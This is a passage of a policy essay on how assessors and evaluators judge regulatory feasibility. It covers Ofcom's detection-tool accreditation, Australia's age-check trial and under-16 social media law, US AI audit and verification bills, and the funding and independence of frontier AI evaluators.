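Ofcom has dealt with part of this problem by splitting the decision in two. Under its *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (May 2026), an assessor first decides whether a tool for detecting terrorism or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content meets minimum standards of accuracy. Ofcom considers privacy, security and the particular service later, when it decides whether to issue a notice. It describes its approach as "broadly aligned" with REPHRAIN's framework, but moves the human rights assessment to the second stage.

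This makes it clearer who is responsible for the value judgement. It also means accreditation reveals little about how well a tool would work on an encrypted service, because the assessor considers accuracy in the abstract. A tool might perform well on a company's servers and badly on an old phone whose owner is trying to defeat it.

The first stage may not show much about accuracy either. Under the draft standards, the assessor gives each answer from the developer five points for robust and comprehensive evidence, one for evidence with notable limitations, and none for missing or misleading evidence. A tool needs at least 80% of the available points for its performance measurements and 40% for each other objective, such as the quality of its data. Ofcom requires developers to report the false positive rate and show that the tool can detect the material, but the draft sets no maximum error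 rate. A well-documented tool that flags one lawful image in a thousand could therefore outscore a badly documented one that flags one in a billion.

In December 2024 Ofcom had proposed that independent tests might follow this audit of documents. In *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), written for Ofcom, the consultancy PUBLIC estimated that a scheme with independent tests would cost between £1.2 million and £9.3 million to set up, compared with £233,000 to £1.8 million for audits alone. Testers would also need illegal images, which very few organisations may lawfully hold. In May 2026 Ofcom decided against mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026).

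Accreditation will therefore depend largely on developers' own tests. Ofcom admits that even if it told developers which data to use, it could not easily check whether they had run the tests honestly. The Gujarat experiment, in which auditors reported more truthfully when others re-measured their readings, suggests this is a serious weakness. Before issuing a notice, Ofcom may still ask for independent testing of whether a tool suits a particular service, and the money for testing would be best spent there.

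The child protection charities NSPCC and Internet Watch Foundation want accreditation to become a respected certificate that encourages developers to apply. The social media company X told Ofcom that no tool could identify specific content without compromising encryption. Another respondent cited a report of a European data protection seminar that described reliable detection as technically impossible while preserving privacy. REPHRAIN's Claudia Peersman took part in that seminar, so the report may not be a fully independent second opinion. Ofcom refused to rule out any type of technology. It noted that suitable technology "may not currently exist", but said it did not yet need to take a view.

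The government published the standards on 4 September 2026 as *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content*. On 16 November Ofcom finalised separate rules requiring large platforms to look for abuse images, including new ones, in publicly shared content. Ofcom said it had no power under the Act to regulate devices, and it left client-side scanning to section 121. For encrypted chats, platforms may judge a whole group by its profile picture, description or coded terms, without reading the messages. Ofcom concedes that this may still interfere significantly with privacy.

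Martin also reports that Ofcom has "a high degree of confidence" in tools that detect abuse images, though not in those for other harms. At least for public content, that weakens the researchers' 2023 claim that reliable tools did not exist. It does not answer the objection about confidentiality, because even a perfectly accurate tool would show some private messages to a third party.

Ofcom had not announced any accredited tool by mid-November, but this does not yet show that no tool could pass. PUBLIC expected the scheme to take six to 14 months to set up and each accreditation to take four to nine months. In a June 2026 letter, an Ofcom official was still asking the government for more resources for this and other work (Griffiths, 2026). If Ofcom had begun setting up the scheme that month, the first result would come between April 2027 and May 2028.

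If no tool passes, Ofcom could still order a company to use its best endeavours to develop one. Success would refute the claim that such a tool is technically infeasible, but failure would be much weaker evidence for it, because a company that opposes scanning has little reason to try hard.

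## Age checks in Australia: a certifier that said the rule could be met

The Australian government paid for a trial of age checks, which found that companies could use them to enforce age limits online. Unlike the British government, which got an answer it did not want from its evaluators, the Australian government had hoped for this result. The body that ran the trial makes its money by certifying age-check products, so unlike an assessor paid by the regulated companies, it had a reason to call the rule feasible.

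### A minimum age of 16

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. Courts can impose penalties of up to A$49.5 million, according to *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a report by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. eSafety has concentrated on ten platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. The law does not stop children from watching videos without logging in.

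All ten platforms promised to take steps to comply, although some disputed that the law covered them or challenged it in court. Some had argued for years that app stores should do more to check ages. Checking ages is difficult because a child can enter a false date of birth, and young people are less likely than adults to have official identity documents.

### How the trial worked

Australia's communications department funded the Age Assurance Technology Trial. After an open tender, it chose the Age Check Certification Scheme (ACCS), a British company, to lead the work. "Age assurance" means any method of finding out how old someone is. Vendors applied to take part and rated the maturity of their own technology, and 48 of them participated, according to the main report, Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A* (2025). Three of the methods in the trial matter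 most for the social media law:

- **Age verification** finds a date of birth in a document or database and checks that it belongs to the user. ACCS ran 11,934 tests on products from 24 providers. Among "mystery shoppers", who tried the products as ordinary users would, the average accuracy was 97%.
- **Age estimation** uses an AI model to predict age, usually from a picture of the face. Thirteen vendors took part, and ACCS ran about 28,000 tests on facial images.
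- **Age inference** draws a conclusion from other facts, such as a person's school year, enrolment to vote or past purchases. ACCS considered it viable, but only as good as the facts and the reasoning behind it, and it warned that some systems risked bias.

About 1,250 to 1,300 people took part in the school tests, which covered 11 schools in five states and territories. ACCS also relied on "practice statements", in which vendors described what their systems could do. Before testing, ACCS worked with vendors to revise statements that were unclear or incomplete (Age Check Certification Scheme, *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part B*, 2025). It later concluded that the mature vendors' statements fairly reflected their products. Because ACCS had helped revise some of the statements, this finding is less impressive than it would be if vendors had written them all without help.

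### A confident headline with large qualifications

In June 2025, about two months before the full report, the Age Assurance Technology Trial (2025) announced it had found "no significant technological barriers" to age checks. The final report repeated this in slightly different words. Communications Minister Anika Wells presented it as evidence that platforms had the technology to protect young people better, according to Biometric Update's *Australia releases Age Assurance Technology Trial final report*.

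The body of the report is more cautious. ACCS found no single product that would suit every use, and none guaranteed to work in every deployment. It declined to say what error rate would be acceptable, because it considered that a policy question. It also tested whether the technologies worked as a whole, not whether each product did. That is a reasonable way to test a claim of technical infeasibility, but it reveals little about the average product a platform might buy.

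The most important qualification concerns AI age estimates for people near the age limit. Australia's law sets an exact age, but ACCS wrote that anyone who expects estimation to enforce an exact age without accepting errors or adding a safety margin shows "a fundamental misunderstanding of the capabilities of age estimation".

### How often AI misjudges teenagers

The table shows how well facial age estimation systems determined whether someone was at least 16. The figures come from the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025).

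| True age | Wrongly passed as 16 or over | Wrongly refused as under 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 25% | – |
| 13 | 38% | – |
| 14 | 59% | – |
| 15 | 73% | – |
| 16 | – | 14% |
| 17 | – | 9% |
| 18 | – | 2% |
| 19 | – | 6% |

A system equally likely to guess too high or too low would pass fewer than half of 15-year-olds. These systems passed nearly three quarters, so they must have tended to overestimate young teenagers' ages. The results cover six providers. ACCS left out two others because they performed consistently badly, so the products on offer were worse overall than those in the table.

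The figure for 15-year-olds comes from only 374 tests. If each child tried all six systems, the tests covered only about 62 children, so the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower than 73%. The figures for 13- and 14-year-olds show the same problem, though, and each comes from more than 1,200 tests.

The report is also internally inconsistent. In the text, ACCS gives the rate of wrong refusals as 8.5% for 16-year-olds and 2.6% for 17-year-olds, well below the figures in its table. ACCS also wrote that a check for age 13 "reliably rejected" 11- and 12-year-olds, but in its results the systems passed 47% of the 11-year-olds and 63% of the 12-year-olds.

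A platform can reduce wrong passes by passing only users who look well over 16 and asking everyone else for stronger proof of age. ACCS recommends this margin, which it calls a buffer. The next table shows the estimated effect of a buffer, assuming that the systems' errors follow a bell curve with the spread that ACCS measured.

| Estimated age needed to pass | 15-year-olds who pass | 16-year-olds who fail |
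|---|---|---|
| 16 | 73% | 14% |
| 19 | about 34% | about 48% |
| 21 | about 14% | about 74% |

With a strict pass mark, most 16-year-olds would need a second check, such as an identity document. ACCS acknowledged that limited access to reliable records makes it hard to verify children's exact ages. It suggested that the government might have to let providers check school or health records without revealing who the user was.

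Other research supports the unfavourable figures. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) rates the assurance from age estimation as low to medium. It cites 2024 tests by NIST, the US standards agency, in which even the best algorithms misjudged teenagers' ages by around three to five years on average. The average error for ages 13 to 15 in the Australian trial was slightly smaller, at 2.7 years, but still far too large to separate a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old.

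Errors also varied with skin tone, averaging 2.55 years for people with the lightest skin and 3.01 years for those with the darkest. ACCS judged this acceptable under a version of the four-fifths rule for hiring. But an average error does not show which groups the systems wrongly refuse more often, and ACCS conceded that it might need to examine this too.

In the main report, ACCS found "no substantial difference" in outcomes for First Nations people, but in the detailed report on age estimation it wrote that its samples of such groups were inadequate. Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis* reports that the Guardian analysed the trial's data and disputed its statement on bias. Tony Allen, the trial's director, welcomed the analysis and said the team had published the data to encourage such work.

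### An assessor that gains from the rule

When a government makes age checks compulsory, vendors sell more of them and have more reason to buy certificates, which ACCS sells. One of its customers is Paravision, whose technology was in the trial through its partner Persona, according to Paravision's *Australia Age Assurance Technology Trial Analysis*. In the main report, ACCS also told vendors they would need independent certification if they wanted a record of how their own product performed. The trade site Biometric Update called the report "a win for the age assurance sector" in *Takeaways from the final report on Australia’s Age Assurance Technology Trial*.

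This case shows the bias towards rules that require more checking. ACCS depends on fees from the age-check industry, which benefits from the law. It was not acting for the platforms, which had little to gain from a finding that they could check ages. The government also wanted a positive answer, because it was already planning the age limit.

In a statement of impartiality in the main report, ACCS said that no government body had directed the work or approved the findings. The statement lists the Australian authorities from which ACCS is independent but does not mention fees from vendors, which are the more obvious concern. ACCS's own committees oversaw ethics and impartiality. An advisory board with members from government, industry, universities and civil society could challenge the team but took no part in the evaluation.

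ACCS also cited "independent validation" by Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales. In the statement ACCS published, Walsh praises the proposal for the trial and expects the trial to produce good results, so his statement is not evidence that the findings are correct.

Publishing the data is a much better defence. ACCS also reported findings that vendors would have preferred to keep quiet. Some vendors were storing full biometric or identity data on every user in case investigators asked for it, and many of those proposing checks in devices, networks or app stores had overstated how mature their technology was.

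The error rates for 14- and 15-year-olds are the most credible part of the report, because they make the products that ACCS certifies look bad. The headline finding deserves more suspicion, because a certifier that wanted more business would have reported the same thing.

### What happened after the law took effect

By mid-December 2025, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, and by March 2026 they had blocked more than 300,000 others. eSafety obtained these figures from the platforms through legally enforceable notices. The figures count accounts, and one child may have had several, including unused ones.

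Surveys of families suggest the law has had a more modest effect. In early 2026, eSafety surveyed 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15. Almost half (49.7%) said their child had an account before the law took effect, and 31.3% said their child still had one afterwards. About seven in ten children who had been on Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok had kept their account on that platform.

The regulator, eSafety, also surveyed children for *Early days, early insights* (2026). The share of 10- to 15-year-olds with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% before the law to 42.1% in March and April, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts*. In the same survey, 81.5% had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks, but that figure exaggerates the law's failure because children can use some platforms without their own account.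 *Australia’s teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a study that found 85% of 12- to 15-year-olds still used social media six months after the law began, a figure that may exaggerate the failure for the same reason.

More children kept their accounts because platforms had not checked their age than because a face scan got it wrong. Two thirds of parents whose child still had an account said the platform had not yet asked the child to prove their age. Parents may not know about every check, but eSafety also found that most platforms used no outside age check at or soon after sign-up. A child could often open an account just by claiming to be 16. Some platforms had not adopted the age signal that Apple's app store offers, although platforms had long argued that app stores should do more.

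Face scans let some children through. At least one platform invited users who had already said they were under 16 to take an age check, in case they had made a mistake. eSafety noted that platforms offering these users face scans would have known that many 14- and 15-year-olds would pass. Some platforms allowed ten or more attempts, although good practice is no more than five.

Even five attempts may be too many. In the trial, a 13-year-old had a 38% chance of passing a check for age 16. If attempts were independent, the chance of passing at least once in five would be 91%. The real figure is probably lower because a system tends to make similar estimates of the same face, but a child who can keep trying in different light or at different angles has a better chance of passing.

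eSafety found no sign that platforms were widely refusing people aged 16 or over. This may be partly because the checks were so easy to pass. If platforms raise their pass marks, many more 16- and 17-year-olds will have to find another way to prove their age.

The government has responded by trying to enforce the rule more strictly. In March, eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. In June, the government proposed doubling the maximum penalties and giving the regulator more power to demand evidence from platforms (Telecompaper's *Australia proposes stronger enforcement and higher penalties for under-16 social media ban*). In October, it was still accusing the companies of stalling (CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges*). Australia's highest court began hearing challenges to the law in November (ABC News' *Australia's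 highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026).

### Technology that exists and a rule that works

ACCS's narrow claim has held up. Products that can check ages exist, and platforms could have used them far more than they did. The law requires platforms to take reasonable steps, and a court would consider what was technically feasible when deciding whether a platform had taken them. After ACCS's trial, a platform would therefore struggle to argue that it had no alternative to accepting the date of birth a user typed in.

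The trial was not designed to test whether the rule can work across a whole country. The children in the school tests had no account to lose and no reason to spend weeks looking for a way around the check. ACCS interviewed staff at Meta and Snap and read their documents, but it did not test every platform's own system. The trial's results also suggest that a face scan alone cannot enforce a limit of 16. An effective system would need further checks that many teenagers may find hard to complete.

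The disappointing results since December do not prove that the rule is infeasible either, since a platform that has not asked children their age has not really tried to comply. According to eSafety, some platforms logged out all their Australian users and made them pass an outside age check before returning. Comparing their results with those of other platforms would give better evidence of how much a determined effort can achieve. eSafety has figures for each platform but is keeping them confidential while its investigations continue.

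## US AI audit laws of 2026: what the assessor may tell the regulator

In 2026 American legislators began to write assessors into AI safety law. Illinois will make large developers hire an auditor every year. California will register auditors and designate some as independent verification organisations (IVOs). A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would license IVOs to judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are good enough. All three measures affect what an assessor gains or loses by telling a government that part of the law does not work.

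### Illinois: an annual audit from 2028

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden, the audit rule covers companies that train AI models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. From January 2028, each company must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages the risk of a catastrophe. The Act defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, which is small for a company of this size.

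The developer chooses the auditor, who checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and assesses its internal controls. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the law and recommend improvements. It must also disclose the auditors' conflicts of interest, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that compares several audit laws. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a redacted copy and sends it to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. Neither Skadden nor the committee describes a rule on how the developer pays the auditor, or a list of conflicts that would disqualify an auditor.

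Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but hardly any exist for frontier AI, so an obvious complaint is that the law requires a profession that does not yet exist. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other business groups made this complaint about AI audits in general when they opposed AB 1405, one of the two California bills. They called the field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked comprehensive standards, rules of conduct for auditors and enough resources for complex audits. BSA, the software trade association, had told New York that outside audits were not feasible.

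The complaint about resources is a claim of capacity infeasibility, and the passage the committee quotes gives no figures. Few companies both train such large models and earn that much, so Illinois needs only a few audits a year, whereas Europe's notified bodies faced thousands of expiring certificates. Auditors also have almost 18 months to prepare. The lack of standards is the more serious problem because it helps developers shop for a lenient auditor.

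OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill. They will have to pay for these audits, so their support is some evidence that they think the audits are possible. The evidence is not strong, since a company may accept a yearly compliance check hoping to avoid something stricter.

California's experience suggests that this complaint can be self-fulfilling. In 2025 the state enacted laws on frontier models and companion chatbots, and earlier drafts of both had required independent audits. The Assembly committee thinks the main obstacle to such requirements has been the lack of rules on who may audit and by what standard. But as long as no law requires audits, few companies buy them and few people have a reason to train as auditors.

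### California: standards before obligations

California chose to build the auditing profession first. AB 1405 sets up a registry of auditors, and SB 813 creates a commission to write standards for them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both in September 2026. The enacted law may differ in detail from the committee's analysis of 1 July, because the bill's author had by then agreed to further amendments.

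In the July version, the commission would write minimum standards for judging whether an AI system complies with state law, and advanced standards for judging whether it goes well beyond that. Auditors with the expertise to apply the advanced standards could become IVOs. The commission would also set procedures for suspending or removing auditors, taking into account conflicts of interest, misrepresentations, poor records and failures to follow the standards.

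The standards are voluntary, so a company decides whether to have an assessment and whom to hire. The analysis describes no rule on payment. An infeasible requirement matters less under a voluntary standard, because a company that cannot meet it can skip the assessment. That would change if a later law made a standard compulsory.

The Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 813 unless legislators amended it. It argued that seven commissioners could not have enough expertise to write standards for fields as different as healthcare, finance and cybersecurity, whereas established standards organisations draw on thousands of experts. It also asked whether the standards would go through the usual public comment. These are reasonable points, and the committee responded by suggesting more staff or specialist working groups. But the Chamber had earlier complained that there were no standards, and it was now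 opposing a body that would write them. It preferred to leave the work to standards organisations, which in Europe missed their deadline for the AI Act.

### The federal bill's two assessors

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) identifies it as H.R. 9925. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to regulate developers and would give two kinds of assessor different jobs.

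A "large" developer, which has spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million over three years, would need a yearly audit of its compliance with its own published framework. The auditor would not need a licence. A "very large" developer, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether its framework and safeguards are adequate, including for models it uses only internally.

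The table compares these roles with those in the state laws. A dash means that Skadden and the Assembly committee describe no rule on that point.

| | Illinois auditor | California auditor or IVO | Federal compliance auditor | Federal IVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | Developer | Company that wants an assessment | Developer | Developer, from licensed bodies |
| Payment | – | – | Cannot depend on the result | Left to regulations |
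| Conflicts of interest | Report must disclose them | Can lead to suspension or removal | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | IVO must be independent of the AI industry |
| What the assessor judges | Compliance with the Act | Whether a system meets or exceeds standards | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Whether safeguards are adequate |
| Who receives the report first | Developer | – | Developer | Developer and government together |

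Only the bill's section on compliance audits bans payments that depend on the result. For IVOs, the Under Secretary would write rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosing sources of funding. An applicant would have to show that it is independent "from the artificial intelligence industry", yet its customers for this work would be the largest companies in that industry. The Under Secretary would have to explain in the regulations how a body can be independent of the companies that pay it.

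The reporting rules are stronger. An IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it before the government saw it. METR, by contrast, needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol. The IVO would also have to describe any material limits on its access or information, and any limits on its ability to assess the developer's framework.

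The public would see less, because the developer would remove trade secrets and other sensitive material before publishing the report, and the government's copy would be exempt from freedom of information requests. Federal or state officials could ask the Under Secretary to review excessive redactions, but an outside scientist checking an IVO's claim that something cannot be measured might find the evidence redacted.

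The bill also deals sensibly with capacity. Very large developers would not need an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one that could take on clients. This avoids Europe's mistake with medical devices, but a single IVO with room for one client would start the one-year period for all of these developers.

### What "acceptable" asks an IVO to judge

The IVO must decide whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The simplest way to express this is

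$$B > p \times H$$

where $B$ is the expected benefit, $p$ the probability of a catastrophe and $H$ the harm it would do. The model passes if $p$ is below $B/H$.

Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $20 billion and a catastrophe would do $500 billion of harm. The model then passes if the probability of catastrophe is below 4%. If one IVO estimated that probability at 2% and another at 6%, they would reach opposite verdicts. Estimates in this field can differ by much more, as METR's did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

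Estimating the benefits is a problem too. If the developer persuades both IVOs that the benefits are worth $40 billion, the limit rises to 8% and both would pass the model, though no safeguard has improved. The bill requires an IVO applying for a licence to explain how it will assess frameworks, governance, monitoring and safeguards, but not how it will estimate benefits. The IVO might well rely on the developer's own forecast.

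The definition also compares total benefits with total risk. A developer could leave a 3% risk of catastrophe in place, even if a cheap safeguard would cut it to 0.1%, as long as the benefits outweigh the 3% risk. The Under Secretary could correct this by setting stricter minimum requirements for frameworks or assessments.

Even if tests gave perfect estimates, somebody would still have to decide how much benefit to a model's users justifies a risk to other people's lives.

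ARI, an advocacy group, objects that the bill leaves this cost-benefit analysis to AI companies when they decide whether to release a model. That is largely correct, because an IVO cannot block a release. The bill would penalise a developer for failing to hire an IVO or give it access, but sets no specific penalty for ignoring the IVO's recommendations. Regulations might make some corrections mandatory. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

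### Demanding too much and demanding too little

An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified fell short of acceptable mitigation, unless it could show that it had identified the failure and recommended adequate corrections, and that the failure happened because the developer did not carry them out.

This rewards an IVO for demanding too much. None of the bill's listed grounds for revocation concerns unnecessary demands, so an IVO that feared revocation would recommend every correction it could think of. It might even create an infeasible requirement by recommending something no developer can do, because the developer's failure to do it would then protect the IVO. American auditors behaved a little like this after 2004, when they tested more internal controls than an effective audit needed.

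An IVO would also have to give an opinion on the developer's response to each report. If it wrongly called a response adequate, it would struggle to blame the developer later, so its safest opinion would always be that the response is inadequate.

The developer, however, chooses the IVO, and the bill's section on IVOs does not stop it from hiring a more lenient one next time. Suppose that an IVO has $n$ clients who all pay the same fee. Adding a demanding correction to a report lowers its chance of losing its licence by $r$ and raises its chance of losing that client by $s$. Losing the licence costs it all $n$ fees, and losing the client costs it one. If it cares only about fees, it will add the correction when

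$$r \times n > s$$

If the correction raises the chance of losing the client by 8 percentage points, an IVO with one client will include it only if it reduces the risk of revocation by more than 8 points. An IVO with four clients needs a reduction of more than 2 points. Few developers would be large enough to need an IVO, so $n$ would be small and each client would be a large share of an IVO's business.

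The risk of revocation is probably also low in an ordinary year. Catastrophes are rare, and without one the Under Secretary would need other evidence that an IVO had missed something. The bill lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings, much as engineering colleges re-measured pollution in Gujarat, but does not require any. The LessWrong essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office" that might not use this power much. IVOs would therefore probably demand too little most of the time, and too much for a while after a serious incident.

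An IVO could try to satisfy both pressures by recommending a long list of cheap corrections, mostly to documents. The client would not mind, and the list would seem to protect the IVO if something went wrong, but it would fail as a defence if the Under Secretary checked whether the corrections were adequate.

Assigning IVOs at random and paying them from a central pool, as in Gujarat, would bring $s$ close to zero, but their only remaining incentive, from the revocation rule, would be to demand more. A regulator that stopped developers from choosing their IVO would also need a check on unnecessary demands, such as a second IVO's opinion on disputed corrections.

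Lawsuits would do little to discipline IVOs. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, even if its work was careless. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the claimant would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence". If a cyberattack caused $2 billion in damage but hurt nobody, the owners of the damaged property could not sue the IVO even for wilful misconduct.

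Some protection from liability makes sense, because a small testing firm could not pay the damages from even one catastrophe and might otherwise never enter the market. But the threat of lawsuits seems to have made American audit firms' complaints about accounting rules more accurate. Immunity would remove that pressure from IVOs and leave licensing as the main check on their accuracy. A limit on damages would protect small firms while keeping some of the pressure.

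### Where an assessor could object to the rule

If an IVO concludes that nobody can verify "acceptable" mitigation as the bill defines it, the natural place to say so is the limitations section of its report. But the bill does not require the Under Secretary to respond, or to find out whether other IVOs have the same difficulty.

Like any interested person, the IVO could also comment on draft regulations and, under American administrative law, petition an agency to change a rule. Neither would help much with the definition of "acceptable", because it is in the bill itself, and once the bill is enacted only Congress could change it. The bill gives assessors no separate way to report that a requirement is unworkable.

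Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many independent verification organisations (IVOs) exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. Because the GAO neither sells nor buys assessments, it would be a more credible source on capacity than an IVO or a developer. The bill requires no similar report on whether the IVOs' methods work.

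The licensing rules discourage an IVO from raising that question. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that every element of the applicant's plan is adequate to "ensure" that the models it assesses achieve acceptable mitigation. An applicant that doubted whether anyone could ensure this would have trouble getting a licence. Later, the Under Secretary must revoke the licence if new technology has made the IVO's methods obsolete. This rule is sensible when a rival has better methods, but it also means that an IVO that reports that no current method works, including its own, gives the Under Secretary evidence for revoking its licence.

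Few IVOs would risk their business by reporting that no available method works. Congress could fix this by protecting the licence of an IVO that supports such a report with evidence other experts can check. It could also require the Under Secretary to publish an answer.

An employee who disagreed with an IVO's silence might not feel safe speaking up either. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill's sponsors dropped their earlier draft's whistleblower protections, which had covered the whole industry. Members of the public could still report safety incidents confidentially, but that would not cover a complaint about an unworkable definition.

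Illinois's auditors have even less room to object. Their reports must recommend ways to improve the developer's compliance but need not suggest changes to the law. An auditor could explain in the methods section that it couldn't check something, and the developer would then pass this on to the state.

California comes closest to offering assessors a proper channel for objecting to a standard. The July version of SB 813 required the commission to review its standards every year and convene working groups to hear from interested parties. The commission could also consult auditors and independent verification organizations (IVOs), but did not have to. Independent experts could submit advanced standards, so an assessor that found an existing standard unworkable could propose another.

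Companies could use the same channel and had a better position in it, because two of the seven commissioners were to come from businesses that develop or use AI. The state's accountancy board had a seat, but AI auditors and IVOs had none. The commission could therefore receive objections to the same standard from both an auditor and a developer, and nothing in the committee's account required either to attach evidence or disclose shared clients.

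### Who wants licensed assessors

The main promoter of IVOs is Fathom, which sponsored SB 813. Fathom (2026) also welcomed the FRONTIER Act as the most complete federal framework yet for third-party verification. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes too fast for fixed rules. He wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*. But verifiers have to measure AI too, and if nobody can tell a good assessment from a bad one, they will compete on price and leniency, as Team-NB feared Europe's notified bodies would.

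The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) is more cautious. The Center thinks outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more expertise, but it writes that reliable evaluations remain "notoriously difficult to construct". The Center sells neither audits nor AI models, so it has less to gain from this warning than an assessor or a developer would. To address its concern about verification, it calls for designing the rules carefully rather than abandoning them.

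The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which supports auditing of frontier AI, called the FRONTIER Act the strongest federal proposal so far but wanted clearer auditing provisions.

In 2024 Anthropic wrote that it was "not obvious" what kind of testing regime would be appropriate or effective, and that it wanted to learn from prototypes. By June 2026 its position had changed, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing and for government power to block unsafe models. The company's proposals, which the Assembly committee quotes, would let evaluators publish their own reviews of a developer's risk report, including complaints about how the developer treated them. Anthropic also suggested government or pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer. Both measures would give evaluators more independence than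 the FRONTIER Act guarantees.

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It was looser than Anthropic's earlier proposal in that evaluators would need no licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators could then object to a requirement more freely, because they would have no licence to lose by admitting that their tests had stopped working. But nobody would screen them for competence, and a developer could shop among them more easily. The best arrangement may be to license the bodies whose verdicts the law relies on, and separately give unlicensed researchers enough access to contradict them.

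### A federal law that could replace the state audits

The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December 2026. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a committee to take up the bill in September. After an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, he also wanted new rules on containing models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September.

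On 19 November three other members of Congress published an outline for another bipartisan safety bill as an alternative (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). On 1 December Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that her party could not wait until 2028 to deliver AI rules. If the current Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before it ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

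According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the sponsors' summary of the federal bill lists the Illinois law among those the bill would override. AVERI wants state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements are ready. If Congress overrode the Illinois law before 2028, the state's first audits would never take place, and nobody would learn whether enough competent auditors would have offered to do them.

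## Frontier AI evaluators: what they say cannot yet be verified

For now, American developers mostly decide whether outsiders may examine their most capable, or "frontier", models before release. Illinois is due to require audits, but the first are more than a year away and Congress may cancel them. The few organisations that do this work often say they cannot verify what policymakers want to know, and a company could use such statements to argue against a safety rule. But there is no clear case of a leading frontier evaluator asking a regulator to relax a rule for developers. Evaluators usually ask for more access to the models, which many developers are reluctant to give.

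### Who pays the evaluators

METR, the non-profit that tested GPT-5.6 Sol, relies mainly on donations. It lists supporters such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and people from the trading firm Jane Street. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. In the six months to August 2026 it raised commitments of around $71 million, according to METR's *Updates*. It needs so much partly because it competes with developers for staff. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, says developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models, so METR has to hire people who might otherwise work for those developers.

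The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts its funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at over 100, compared with 21 to 50 employees at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. Apollo specialises in detecting deception by AI models and has worked with all the frontier developers on tests before release. It also promotes a monitoring product, Watcher, so it has a commercial interest in persuading people that models need monitoring. AVERI, the auditing institute, mainly promotes frontier audits and proposes how they should work. Funding across the field comes from both philanthropy and payments by developers, though METR refuses company money.

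These bodies are less independent of one another than of the developers. AISI helps fund METR. Staff of METR and Apollo helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose corresponding author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI. AVERI also helped write Apollo's May 2026 paper on access. When all four agree that something cannot be verified, a regulator therefore has less evidence than four independent opinions would provide. METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The contract makes METR less likely to speak for industry, but it also gives METR a reason to be tactful about European rules.

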